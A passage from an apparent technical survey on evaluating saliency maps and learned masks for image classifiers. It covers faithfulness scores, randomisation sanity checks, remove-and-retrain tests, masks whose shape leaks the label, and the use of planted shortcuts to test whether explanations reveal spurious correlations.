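| Pixel average precision | 0.83 | 1.00 | localisation |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.60 | faithfulness |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.40 | faithfulness |

With a real classifier, the probability may also fall because a half-deleted photograph is unfamiliar. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, warns that results are sensitive to the size of the removed patches, what replaces them, and whether the experimenter tracks the predicted class or the true one. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* reports that the shape of the removed region can also improve a deletion score, regardless of what the region contained. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a plainly incorrect map, Fake-CAM, that can outscore leading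 methods on existing faithfulness metrics.

Dabkowski and Gal proposed a score that avoids partly erased images. Their saliency metric takes the tightest rectangle around the mask, enlarges that crop to the classifier's input size, and computes

s(a, p) = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

where a is the crop's share of the image area and p is the probability the classifier gives the class after seeing only the crop. Lower is better. A crop of a quarter of the image with a probability of 0.8 scores −1.39 + 0.22 = −1.16, while the whole image with a probability of 0.9 scores 0 + 0.11 = 0.11. The floor of 0.05 prevents tiny crops from dominating the average. Cropping also leaves no room for the adversarial patterns that a mask can draw on an image.

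The saliency metric is meant to measure faithfulness by testing whether a small region is enough for the classifier. But the region is a rectangle, which may include a lot that the mask had hidden. If a mask marks a bird in one corner and a patch of water in the opposite one, the crop is almost the entire picture. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) tried a related test, which crops to the top 10 to 50% of pixels and checks whether the prediction stays the same. This test clearly separated real saliency maps from random ones for only one classifier, a vision transformer.

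### Randomising the classifier

If a map explains what a classifier has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. Adebayo and colleagues based two sanity checks on this idea. In the parameter-randomisation test, they replaced a network's parameters with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In the data-randomisation test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the same images with the true labels.

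Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the layer-randomisation test, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed. Its maps stayed the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised, so nobody could use them to find faults in what the network had learned.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. It adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. Randomizing the network's blocks scrambled the signs of the values in the map almost at once, but a viewer who looked only at their size would have missed this. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomized, because the multiplication carries the photograph's structure into the map whatever the network has learned.

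These tests can only rule a method out, because a map may change with the classifier and still mark the wrong region each time. The failures are also open to dispute, since *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. Its test images contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and separate networks learned to name one or the other. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label and passed the modified check.

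### Removing pixels and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) deals with the problem of unfamiliar, half-deleted images by retraining. Its remove-and-retrain test, ROAR, takes the pixels a map ranks highest in every training and test image and replaces them with the average colour, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images. If the map found the important pixels, the new network should be much less accurate.

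When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet's images, the accuracy of an existing ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to about 0.5%, but a ResNet-50 trained on the altered images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from lost information.

By this test, three common methods (plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients) were no better than an edge filter or a random ranking of pixels. Two methods did far better than random. Both compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of the image, then one averages the squared gradients and the other takes the variance of the gradients. The results held across ImageNet, a food dataset and a bird dataset.

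One drawback of ROAR for work on shortcuts is that the retrained network is not the one the map was supposed to explain. Suppose the original classifier recognises waterbirds by their bills, and a map correctly marks the bills. A network retrained on images without the bills can learn to use the water instead, and its accuracy may barely fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide a good ranking in this way, and they measure accuracy at several levels of removal to look for a sudden drop.

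The test also favours blurry maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, first compared two ways of removing pixels without using information from any classifier. When they removed half of each bird photograph, accuracy after retraining was 71% if the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28% if they formed one random rectangle. Scattered gaps are easy to fill in, but a rectangle can remove the whole bird.

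They then blurred existing saliency maps before running ROAR. Blurring a map cannot add information about the classifier, because the blur uses only the map. Even so, it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a later variant designed to remove some of ROAR's confounds. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps with their scores.

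### Agreement between scores, and usefulness to people

Different faithfulness scores often favour different methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews work by Tomsett and colleagues, who found that several popular scores correlate only weakly, and that the method ranked highest by one is often ranked lowest by another. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* also found that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion produced different rankings. A paper that reports only one score can therefore make its method look better than another reasonable score would.

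High scores don't guarantee that people can use the maps either. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compared deletion, insertion and a third faithfulness score with how useful each method was in practice, and all three were poor predictors of usefulness. Saliency maps helped on two of the three datasets, but on ImageNet no method improved on the baseline. The regions highlighted for the two classes looked more alike on ImageNet than on the other datasets, which may partly explain the result, since seeing where a classifier found its evidence is little help if the evidence for both answers looks the same.

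### Masks for any classifier

Żołna and colleagues wanted masks that cover all the useful evidence in an image, including evidence that a given classifier ignores. They imagined a dataset in which every image shows the same picture twice, side by side. One classifier could use only the left copy and another only the right, with equal accuracy. A mask made for either classifier would cover only half of the evidence.

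They solve this by alternating between training the classifier and training the masking network. The classifier is trained on whole images and on images with the masked region hidden, so it learns to use what remains visible. The masking network is then trained to hide enough of each image that a classifier drawn from a pool of earlier versions can't confidently predict the class, while a penalty limits the mask's area. As in COMET, any evidence left outside the mask creates pressure to enlarge it.

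Żołna and colleagues reached a localisation error of 36.1% on ImageNet with this method, compared with 53.5% when they trained the same masking network against one fixed classifier. A further test suggests that the fixed version did so badly because its masks disrupted the image without removing the object. Those masks also lowered the accuracy of most other networks, but much of that accuracy returned when a standard program filled the hidden areas from the surrounding pixels. Filling in the images masked by the pool-trained network did not restore accuracy.

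The method also worked on object classes it had not seen in training. When the masking network and classifiers trained on only 500 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the error over all 1,000 was 40.0%, against 36.9% for a comparable version trained on every class. The masking network had evidently learned something general about what an object looks like.

### Phang and colleagues' comparison

Phang and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, tested which parts of such systems matter. Their small masking network has two convolutional layers. It takes the internal activations of a ResNet-50 classifier as input and, unlike Dabkowski and Gal's network, does not receive the correct class. They changed one design choice at a time, keeping the version with the lowest localisation error before moving on to the next. For these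 comparisons, they held out 50,000 images from ImageNet's training set.

They began with the training objective. One option shows the classifier only the masked region and rewards a high probability for the correct class. The other two hide the region, and either push down the probability of the correct class or push the probabilities of all classes towards equality. Every version also has penalties on the mask's area and roughness. Phang and colleagues trained each against a fixed classifier and against a pool like that of Żołna and colleagues:

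| Training objective | Localisation error, fixed (%) | Localisation error, pool (%) | Saliency metric, fixed | Saliency metric, pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the region | 39.8 | 40.3 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Hide it, lower the class | 41.2 | 34.0 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Hide it, equalise the classes | 39.7 | 34.3 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Show it; hide it, lower the class | 38.0 | 33.8 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Show it; hide it, equalise the classes | 35.7 | 33.4 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

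Lower scores are better. Combining the two kinds of objective gave the best localisation for both the fixed classifier and the pool. This supports Dabkowski and Gal's decision to require a region that is enough for the classifier to recognise the class and whose removal prevents it from doing so. The pool did better than the fixed classifier whenever the objective involved hiding the region. But with the combined objective its advantage was 2.3 points, far less than the 17.4 points Żołna and colleagues reported. Their fixed version used only a hiding objective and had no roughness penalty, so much of its large error probably came from poor training rather than from using a single classifier.

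The next choice was which of the classifier's five main blocks should feed the masking network. The late blocks worked much better, even though their grids are coarser (7 by 7 positions in the last block, compared with 56 by 56 in the first). With the pool, the error was 71.9% using the first block alone, 35.2% using the last, and 33.2% using the last two, about the same as with all five. Knowing roughly where the classifier detects high-level features evidently helps more in finding the object than fine detail does.

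Filling the hidden area did not improve localisation. With the last two blocks and a fixed classifier, the error was 36.1% with no fill, 36.2% with blur, and over 39% with either of two neural networks that fill in missing regions. One of these networks improved the saliency metric, from 0.04 to −0.03. Phang and colleagues suggest that a realistic fill matters less for a classifier in the pool, because it was trained on masked images. The hard masks they trained with Gumbel-softmax localised worse than soft ones.

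They then trained the recommended version on the full training set and tested it on ImageNet's official validation images. The error was 35.8% with the pool and 39.7% with a fixed classifier. Dabkowski and Gal's 36.9% is between the two, but their network had the advantage of being given the correct class.

The masking network needed surprisingly little training data. With ten examples from each of the 1,000 classes, the pool version had an error of 38.5%. This was 0.7 points worse than using all the training images for the same number of steps, and 2.7 points worse than the fully trained version. Using 125 examples from each of 100 classes gave a higher error despite the larger total, so the variety of classes mattered more than the number of examples. The masking network has little left to learn because the classifier's late layers already respond to objects and their positions.

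Both versions passed the parameter-randomisation test and ROAR, but neither result is strong evidence that the masks are faithful. The masking network takes the classifier's activations as input, so randomising the classifier would probably change the masks even if they were unfaithful. The roughness penalty makes the masks smooth, and Song and colleagues later found that smoothness improves ROAR scores.

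### A box in the centre, and masks that explain no classifier

Phang and colleagues also scored a mask that requires no learning, a fixed box over the central half of every image. On the held-out images, its saliency metric was −0.09, better than the −0.03 of their best learned mask. But its localisation error was 68.1%, worse than that of nearly all the learned masks.

The central box scores well because halving the area lowers the metric by 0.69, while the loss of confidence raises it by only about 0.16. The whole image's score of 0.44 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 0.64 for the correct class, and the box's score corresponds to about 0.55. Confidence falls only slightly because most subjects are in the middle. A crop can therefore score well even when it is chosen without using the image or the classifier.

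Learned masks sometimes score better than a central box. In Dabkowski and Gal's test, with GoogLeNet as the classifier, their learned masks scored 0.318 and a central box 0.645, where lower is better. The objects' true boxes scored 0.284. A saliency score is hard to interpret unless the same table includes a central box scored with the same classifier and images.

Even two localisation scores can rank methods differently. The masking network trained against a fixed classifier to hide the region and lower the class score had the highest pixel average precision in the comparison, 64.2, but its localisation error of 41.2% was among the worse results. Pixel average precision depends on the ranking of all the pixels, while localisation error depends on a single box drawn at one threshold. Phang and colleagues also computed the two scores on different images, because pixel average precision needs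 object outlines, which ImageNet lacks.

The pool version localises objects better but is less useful as an explanation. Phang and colleagues say the two versions address different notions of saliency, and that the pool version may be inadequate for interpreting a specific classifier. Its masks are meant to cover every region that some classifier could use. The saliency metric does not settle which version is more faithful, since the fixed classifier scored better in four of the five rows above but the pool scored better in the final test, by 0.52 to 0.59. If a particular network recognises waterbirds by the lake, a pool-trained mask may still cover the bird, because other classifiers could have used it. To find out what that network relies on, the mask must be trained against it alone, even if it then fits the bird less well.

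## When the shape of the mask gives away the label

A masking network trained against a fixed classifier can exploit only what that classifier already responds to, but the classifier must then classify partly hidden images unlike those it was trained on. Several methods avoid this mismatch by training a new predictor on the masked images alongside the masking network. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that a pair trained this way can reach high accuracy with masks that explain nothing, because the masking network identifies the class and the predictor learns to infer it from which pixels are visible.

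The methods they examined, L2X and INVASE, both look for the two networks that maximise the average, over the training images, of

log q(y | masked image) − λ · R(m)

Here q is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label y, R(m) is a penalty that grows with the number of pixels the mask keeps, and λ is the weight of that penalty. INVASE gives each pixel a probability of staying visible and draws a hard mask from these probabilities. L2X fixes the number of visible pixels in advance and uses Gumbel-softmax to choose them. The formula does not require the information about the label to come from the values of the visible pixels.

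### A code for ten digits

MNIST is a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. Suppose the masking network has learned to recognise the digits. For an image of a 0 it keeps only the first pixel of the top row, for a 1 only the second, and so on. These pixels are black in almost every image, so their values don't help tell the digits apart. Hidden pixels get a special value that never occurs in a real image, so the predictor can tell them from visible black pixels. The predictor then needs only ten rules, such as "if the third pixel is visible, answer 2". If the masking network recognises every digit, the pair's accuracy is 100%.

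The training objective favours this solution. With λ at 0.01 per pixel, a pair that doesn't use the code might keep 50 pixels of each digit's strokes and give the correct digit a probability of 0.95, for a score of −0.05 − 0.50 = −0.55. The pair with the code scores 0 − 0.01 = −0.01, doing better on both accuracy and mask size.

A fixed classifier can't take part in such a code, because its parameters don't change in response to the masks.

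### Two situations in which the code is optimal

Jethani and colleagues proved that this can happen in two situations. In the first, the image fully determines the label, there are no more classes than pixels, and every extra visible pixel adds to the penalty. The best pair of networks then keeps at most one pixel per image. This is because the mask must be able to take K forms to identify one of K classes, and a mask that keeps one of D pixels can take D forms. If K is no larger than D, one pixel is enough for perfect prediction, and any pair that keeps more pixels incurs a higher penalty without predicting better.

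Larger units don't remove the problem. If a vision transformer cuts an image into 196 patches, there are too few single-patch masks to give each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes its own, but there are 19,110 masks that keep two patches. Masks can also encode uncertainty. One mask could stand for "certainly a 3" and another for "70% a 3, 30% an 8", and the predictor could output the matching probabilities for each.

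The second situation involves features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting death in patients with chest pain. If a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, is abnormal, heart imaging is informative. If troponin is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin value to choose which scan to show the predictor, without showing the value itself. Because the choice of scan reveals whether troponin was abnormal, the pair predicts as well as if troponin were visible and avoids the penalty for showing it. The resulting explanation leaves out troponin, even though it affected every prediction.

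### Digits and chest X-rays

To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues introduced EVAL-X, a test that trains a separate evaluator on images with random masks. These masks keep each pixel with probability one half, regardless of the image. Their shapes carry no information about the label, so the evaluator has to learn from the pixels' values. The evaluator then classifies images with the tested masks applied.

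They used the same idea in a new method, REAL-X. Its predictor trains only on random masks, and the masking network learns to choose regions from which this predictor can recognise the class. They also built a control, BASE-X, which copies REAL-X's optimisation but trains the predictor on the learned masks. The results on MNIST were:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor (%) | Accuracy under EVAL-X (%) |
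|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

A network given the full images scored 97.8%. L2X scored nearly as high with a single pixel, but the evaluator did little better than guessing when given the same pixel. BASE-X encoded the label of some 1s and 7s by keeping only a few pixels or none. BASE-X's large drop in accuracy shows that REAL-X does better because of how its predictor is trained, not because of its optimiser.

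EVAL-X may underrate small masks that are informative. A random mask on a 784-pixel image almost always keeps between 350 and 435 pixels, so the evaluator is trained on practically no images that show only one pixel or 50. This hardly matters for L2X, since no single pixel can identify a digit.

The second test used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% under EVAL-X, and BASE-X's fell from 74.3% to 51.7%. Two radiologists ranked the methods on 50 X-rays by whether the visible regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and L2X came last with 3.57. This ranking measures whether the masks show what a doctor would need, so it is closer to a localisation score than to a test of faithfulness.

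Retraining tests such as ROAR are a poor check for masks whose shape encodes the label. Jethani and colleagues point out that a network retrained on the masked images can learn the code again.

### Masks that avoid the digit

Zhmoginov, Fischer and Sandler (2019), in *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery*, had already produced the same failure in a small experiment. Their method trains hard masks with an information bottleneck, which minimises

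β · I(masked image; image) − I(masked image; label)

Here, I denotes mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term minimizes the information the masked image contains about the original, while the second keeps the masked image informative about the label. InfoMask, which another group developed independently to locate disease in chest X-rays, uses a similar idea with soft masks.

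With a bottleneck of this kind, the mask can still encode the label. Zhmoginov and colleagues note that with two classes, the mask could be empty for one class and show a few unremarkable pixels for the other. The masked image would then fully reveal the label while showing almost nothing of the picture.

Zhmoginov and colleagues added four solid rectangles to each picture of an MNIST digit from 0 to 4, giving the masking network something besides the digit to select. The trained masks mostly selected rectangles and often avoided the digit, yet the classifier's accuracy was about 99%. The researchers then opened an extra, randomly placed window in each mask. This only adds visible pixels, so a classifier that relied on the digit's strokes should have stayed fairly accurate, but accuracy fell to about 33% for some digits. Part of the drop occurred because the altered masks were unfamiliar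 to the classifier. After further training on them, its accuracy on the worst digit rose to 70.3%, still far below 99%.

With random windows opened throughout training, the masks moved onto the distinctive parts of the digits, and accuracy with the windows stayed above 93% for every digit. The random windows make a code for the label in the mask's shape unreliable, because the predictor can no longer distinguish the openings the masking network chose from the random ones.

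The case was less clear-cut for photographs of house numbers, where the task was to count the digits. Under a strict limit on information, the masks hid the digits and showed their surroundings. Masks for one-digit numbers were almost fully open, and those for four-digit numbers mostly closed. The total size of the mask alone predicted the count with 59% accuracy, only three percentage points below the classifier that received the masked photograph. These masks were not purely a code for the count, because the outline of the hidden area reflects the length of the number. Still, adding random windows during training moved nearly all the masks onto the digits.

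### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition that covers both of Jethani and colleagues' situations. Let v be the set of pixels a mask keeps, a their values, and E_v a variable that equals 1 when the mask selects exactly the set v. The mask is encoding if, for some selections that occur with positive probability,

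P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

The right-hand side is what can be inferred about the label from the visible values alone. The left-hand side also uses the fact that the masking network chose these pixels. In the ten-digit code, the third pixel of the top row is black in all pictures, so seeing it leaves the probability of a 2 at about 10%. Knowing that the masking network selected it raises the probability to 100%.

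A small example shows why EVAL-X can miss some cases. Let a, b and c be coin flips with values 0 or 1. The label equals a 90% of the time when c is 1, and equals b 90% of the time when c is 0. A selector uses c to show only the relevant value, a or b, which then matches the label 90% of the time. But a alone matches the label only 70% of the time, because it is relevant in half the cases and no better than a guess in the rest. The selection adds information because it depends on c, which is hidden.

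EVAL-X scores a selection by the average logarithm of the probability its evaluator gives the true label. The scores work out as follows:

| What the selection shows | EVAL-X score | Encoding? |
|---|---|---|
| c and the relevant flip | −0.33 | no |
| Only the relevant flip | −0.44 | yes |
| Always a | −0.61 | no |

Puli and colleagues prove that EVAL-X always gives its best score to a selection without encoding. But when a selector may show only one feature, EVAL-X scores the encoding selection higher than the one without encoding. ROAR is worse because it can give an encoding selection the best possible score.

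Puli and colleagues built an image version of this problem from photographs of cats and dogs. Each picture had two animals on the right and colour patches on the left, and the colour determined which animal gave the label. REAL-X could show only one of the four patches. In every picture it showed the relevant animal and hid the colour that had guided the choice, so all its masks were encoding. Training the predictor on random masks had prevented it from learning a code, but the masking network could still use hidden pixels to select what to show.

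Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, starts with the EVAL-X score and subtracts a penalty for how much the selection reveals about the label beyond the visible values. With a large enough penalty weight, every encoding selection scores below every non-encoding one. In the cats-and-dogs test, showing only the relevant animal scored −0.41 under EVAL-X, ahead of the −0.61 for always showing the same animal. Under STRIPE-X, it scored −0.87 and ranked below always showing the same animal. The guarantee depends on good estimates of the probabilities, which requires training more models, and Puli and colleagues warn that errors in the estimates can produce wrong rankings.

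People can also design selections to evade EVAL-X. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) did this with film reviews, picking words by how strongly they are associated with the classifier's predicted label. Ten words per review were enough for an EVAL-X accuracy of 83.7%, which is high enough that the test's users would not suspect encoding.

### Hiding a feature to reveal it

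Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, extended the proofs to what they call switch features. The label depends on which of several ranges such a feature falls in, but not on its exact value within that range. For example, suppose the label depends on whether a dot in the corner of an image is bright or dark. The masking network can show the dot when it is dark and hide it when it is bright. The predictor learns that a hidden dot is bright, so it predicts as well as before, and the two networks avoid the penalty for showing the dot in bright images. A user would wrongly conclude that the dot was irrelevant in those images.

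The result holds for any number of classes and for numerical predictions. Without losing accuracy, a masking network can hide the feature at least as often as the feature falls in its most common range. If bright and dark dots are equally common, the network can hide the feature in at least half of all images. The result shows that such a network is possible, but training may not find it.

Ellinson and colleagues used synthetic data with eleven numerical features, where the sign of the eleventh determined which of the others mattered. That made the eleventh feature relevant in every case, but INVASE selected it only about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%. REAL-X and their own method, Hide&Seek, both selected it a median of 100% of the time.

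REAL-X's perfect score here is consistent with its failure on the cats and dogs. On the synthetic data it could select as many features as it needed, though selecting more was penalised, so it could include the switch feature. On the cats and dogs it could select only one patch, and the colour didn't help its predictor without an animal.

### Remedies and their costs

Training the predictor on random masks, as REAL-X does, makes its task much harder, because it has to predict well from any subset of pixels and the number of subsets doubles with each added pixel. On Jethani and colleagues' synthetic data, up to 10.7% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with at most 3.1% for INVASE. *Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2023) adds that when hidden features are replaced with a constant value, the ideal predictor has sudden jumps that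 a neural network struggles to fit.

Another option is to fill the hidden part so that the predictor can't see where the mask was. Hide&Seek replaces each hidden feature with a random value drawn from the same feature in the data. In the dot example, a hidden dot would appear bright or dark at random, so hiding it would no longer give away the label. The two networks can then train together. A run on the synthetic data took 5 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and over an hour for INVASE.

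The full guarantee, however, requires replacement values that fit the visible part of the image, and Hide&Seek draws each feature separately. Ellinson and colleagues found no sign of leakage even when they made the synthetic features strongly correlated. Photographs are harder, because independently drawn pixels in a smooth sky look like noise, and the predictor could easily make out the mask's shape. In their only image test, on handwritten 3s and 8s, Ellinson and colleagues compared the highlighted patches by eye.

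Senetaire and colleagues instead fill the hidden part with samples from a generative model. They tested this on images showing a digit and an item of clothing side by side in random order, with the digit as the label. A mask that keeps pixels from the clothing can help the predictor only through its shape or position. With about 10% of the pixels visible, masks selected fewer pixels on the clothing side with the generated fill than with a constant fill or REAL-X's approach. For detecting smiles in photographs of faces, the generated fill did about as well as a constant fill. Like the fill that Covert and colleagues recommend, it needs a good image generator.

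Zhmoginov and colleagues changed the bottleneck to reward only the information that the visible pixels add once the mask's shape is known. On the digits with rectangles, this produced masks that covered the digits and were nearly independent of the label, with 94% classification accuracy. The new objective failed when the task was to detect whether a picture contained an added rectangle. A mask that opens only when there is a rectangle reveals the answer, so the objective discourages it. The network instead learned a mask that was open at the borders and almost closed in the centre, where slight variations still allowed the classifier to detect rectangles almost perfectly. The objective also needs several extra models to estimate its terms, and Zhmoginov and colleagues doubt that these estimates would be good enough for realistic photographs.

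Restricting the masking network is simpler. A network that decides whether to mask each pixel using only a small window around it can't recognise a digit and signal the label by marking a distant corner. But the window has to be about the size of the relevant feature, which is often unknown, and the network can't use the rest of the scene to find an object. Restricting the mask's shape also helps. A single Gaussian spot, for example, can encode little about the label compared with a free choice of pixels, although its position could still carry some information. Aniraj and colleagues' part-based selector has further constraints, and one of their experiments removes enough of them to leave an ordinary selector and predictor.

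Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) conclude in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* that, to rule out leakage completely, the probability of choosing a region must depend only on that region's contents. A masking network that looks at the whole image normally breaks this rule. Even one that simply picks out the clearest bird reveals that there was no clearer bird elsewhere, though this may give little information about the label. In a toy problem with ten binary features, they calculated the best accuracy possible without leakage for each number of visible features, and L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all exceeded it.

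SUWR, a method from Oosterhuis and colleagues, starts with everything hidden and reveals the image in steps. At each step, it uses only the visible patches to choose whether to stop or which patch to reveal next. It can never hide a patch again, so hidden pixels can't influence the choice. One drawback is that the first choice can't depend on the image, even if the object is in an unusual place. The method also needs many steps for large images. Oosterhuis and colleagues tested it on small pictures of digits and clothing. On clothing, six patches gave higher accuracy than ten patches from a method that uses the same positions for every picture. They left larger images to future work.

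### Why a mask on the background is a different fault

If a classifier recognises waterbirds by the lake, a mask that selects the lake is faithful, and the fault lies in what the classifier learned. The visible water does predict the label in the training data, and knowing that the mask selected it need not add any information about the label, so the mask is not encoding by Puli and colleagues' definition. It would also do well under EVAL-X, because an evaluator trained on the same photographs learns the same link between water and waterbirds. Someone who sees the mask can find the shortcut and try to correct it with different training data. When the mask instead carries a code for the label, the mask itself is misleading, and changing the backgrounds in the training data would not stop the two networks from using a code.

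The two faults can also occur together. Suppose a masking network shows the bird's head when the background is water and its tail when the background is land. Every mask lies on the bird, so the network would do well on a localisation score that counts only whether the visible pixels belong to the object. But if the predictor has learned that a visible head means "waterbird", its prediction still depends on the background. This could happen even with a hard mask applied to the input. An experimenter can test for it by replacing the background, letting the masking network produce a new mask, and seeing whether the prediction changes. Keeping the old mask would miss the problem, because the background affects the prediction only through the choice of mask.

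## Looking for unknown shortcuts with saliency maps

Researchers who use the Waterbirds images already suspect the background, so a mask over the lake is easy to interpret. A hospital testing an X-ray classifier may not know what shortcut to expect. Its engineers will find a shortcut with saliency maps only if they inspect images that contain it and recognise the marked region as a problem. Researchers can measure how well maps help people find shortcuts by planting one in the training images, because they then know what a correct map should show.

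### A tag, stripes and a blurred background

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three signals in images: a hospital's text tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. They used X-rays of hands (sorted into five age groups), X-rays of knees (graded for arthritis) and photographs of ten dog breeds. Each signal appeared with only one class. The tag, for example, appeared on hand X-rays of children before puberty, so a network could recognise that class by the tag alone.

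To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images it had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as a shortcut model if more than 85% of these images switched to the linked class. For a normal model, the share that switched had to stay below 10% for every class and all three signals.

They tested four maps, all based on gradients: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image), Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. They compared maps by structural similarity, a score of how alike two pictures look. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. The results for hand X-rays were:

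| Map | Shortcut model's map vs the tag | Normal model's map vs the tag | Shortcut vs normal model, untagged images | Shortcut model's map vs the blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

In images with a tag, the shortcut models' maps matched an ideal map of the tag moderately well, but so did the maps of normal models, which ignored the tag. For dog photographs, the structural similarity between the plain-gradient maps and the ideal map was 0.76 for normal models and 0.71 for shortcut models, so a map that marked the tag was not evidence that the network used it. Structural similarity may exaggerate the problem, because two mostly dark maps score as similar even when they mark different areas.

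Blur was much harder to detect. Across the three tasks, the maps' similarity to the blurred region was only 0.13 to 0.35, even in images that contained the blur. Blur changes the look of a large area, whereas a tag is a small object with edges that a map can outline.

The untagged images are what an engineer who doesn't know about the tag would inspect. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this engineer. The guided backpropagation results clearly support this conclusion, because the maps were nearly the same for both models, much as they had been in the 2018 sanity checks. The other three methods gave only weakly similar maps, so the shortcut may have changed them. But an engineer would struggle to use this difference without a normal model for comparison, and two normal models trained from different starting points might differ as much. *Explainer Divergence Scores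 (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues, using a different score, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts.

### Would people reject the classifier?

The 2022 study also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Participants saw the classifier's predictions either alone or with one of three explanations: SmoothGrad maps, a ranking of the most influential training images, or TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept the user has chosen.

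Without a warning, the median rating of a shortcut model was 4 for people who saw only predictions and 3 for those who saw any of the explanations. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. With a warning, the median stayed at 3 for SmoothGrad and fell to 2 only for TCAV. TCAV can't find a shortcut that nobody has thought of, because someone has to name the concept and collect examples of it first.

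### What this implies for learned masks

None of the four maps was a learned mask, so the numbers don't apply directly to learned masks. But a learned mask also can't mark a tag in an untagged image, because it can only keep or hide what is in the picture.

Learned masks may raise fewer false alarms because, when a masking network trains against a fixed classifier, keeping a tag that the classifier ignores adds to the area penalty without raising the class probability. Blur could be a greater problem for masks than for gradients, because several methods fill the hidden region with a blurred copy of the image. Suppose a classifier treats a blurred background as evidence for "beagle". A mask that shows only the dog would create that background and keep the probability of "beagle" high, so the dog would appear to be sufficient. Measuring the size of these effects would require repeating the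 planted-signal experiment with learned masks.

### Shortcuts that stay in one place

Saliency maps can sometimes reveal a shortcut even on images that don't contain it. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, adds a white square of 5 by 5 pixels to the top-left corner of every training image of a car and to none of the cats. On test images with the square, the highest value of a plain gradient map fell on the square 96% of the time, and the highest value of a Grad-CAM map did so 100% of the time. On images without the square, the highest values still fell on that corner 56% and 92% of the time, because the network had learned to use that corner. This would probably not happen with a shortcut whose position varies from image to image.

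*Seeing Why* (2026) describes a similar shortcut that nobody had planted. Its maps for a small experimental quantum classifier showed the evidence for "leopard" running along the top edge of the picture. The top row of the leopard pictures was dark, with an average brightness of 50 compared with 150 for the other classes. Replacing a border two pixels wide with each picture's average colour cut the accuracy on leopards to 10% and the overall accuracy from 62% to 47%. This is good evidence that a map can reveal an unsuspected shortcut, but this one was about as easy to notice as a shortcut can be, because it was visible, always in the same place and far from the animal.

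### Combining maps from many images

A watermark that appears in only a few pictures, each time in a different corner, is easy to miss when inspecting saliency maps one by one. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, address this with segment attribution tables. A segmentation model divides each image into named parts, such as "eyes" or "mane". The method averages the saliency values within each part, takes the absolute value, and ranks the parts, then averages the results by name over many images. A watermark therefore counts as the same part wherever it appears, and averaging per pixel keeps a large body from outweighing a small watermark because of its size.

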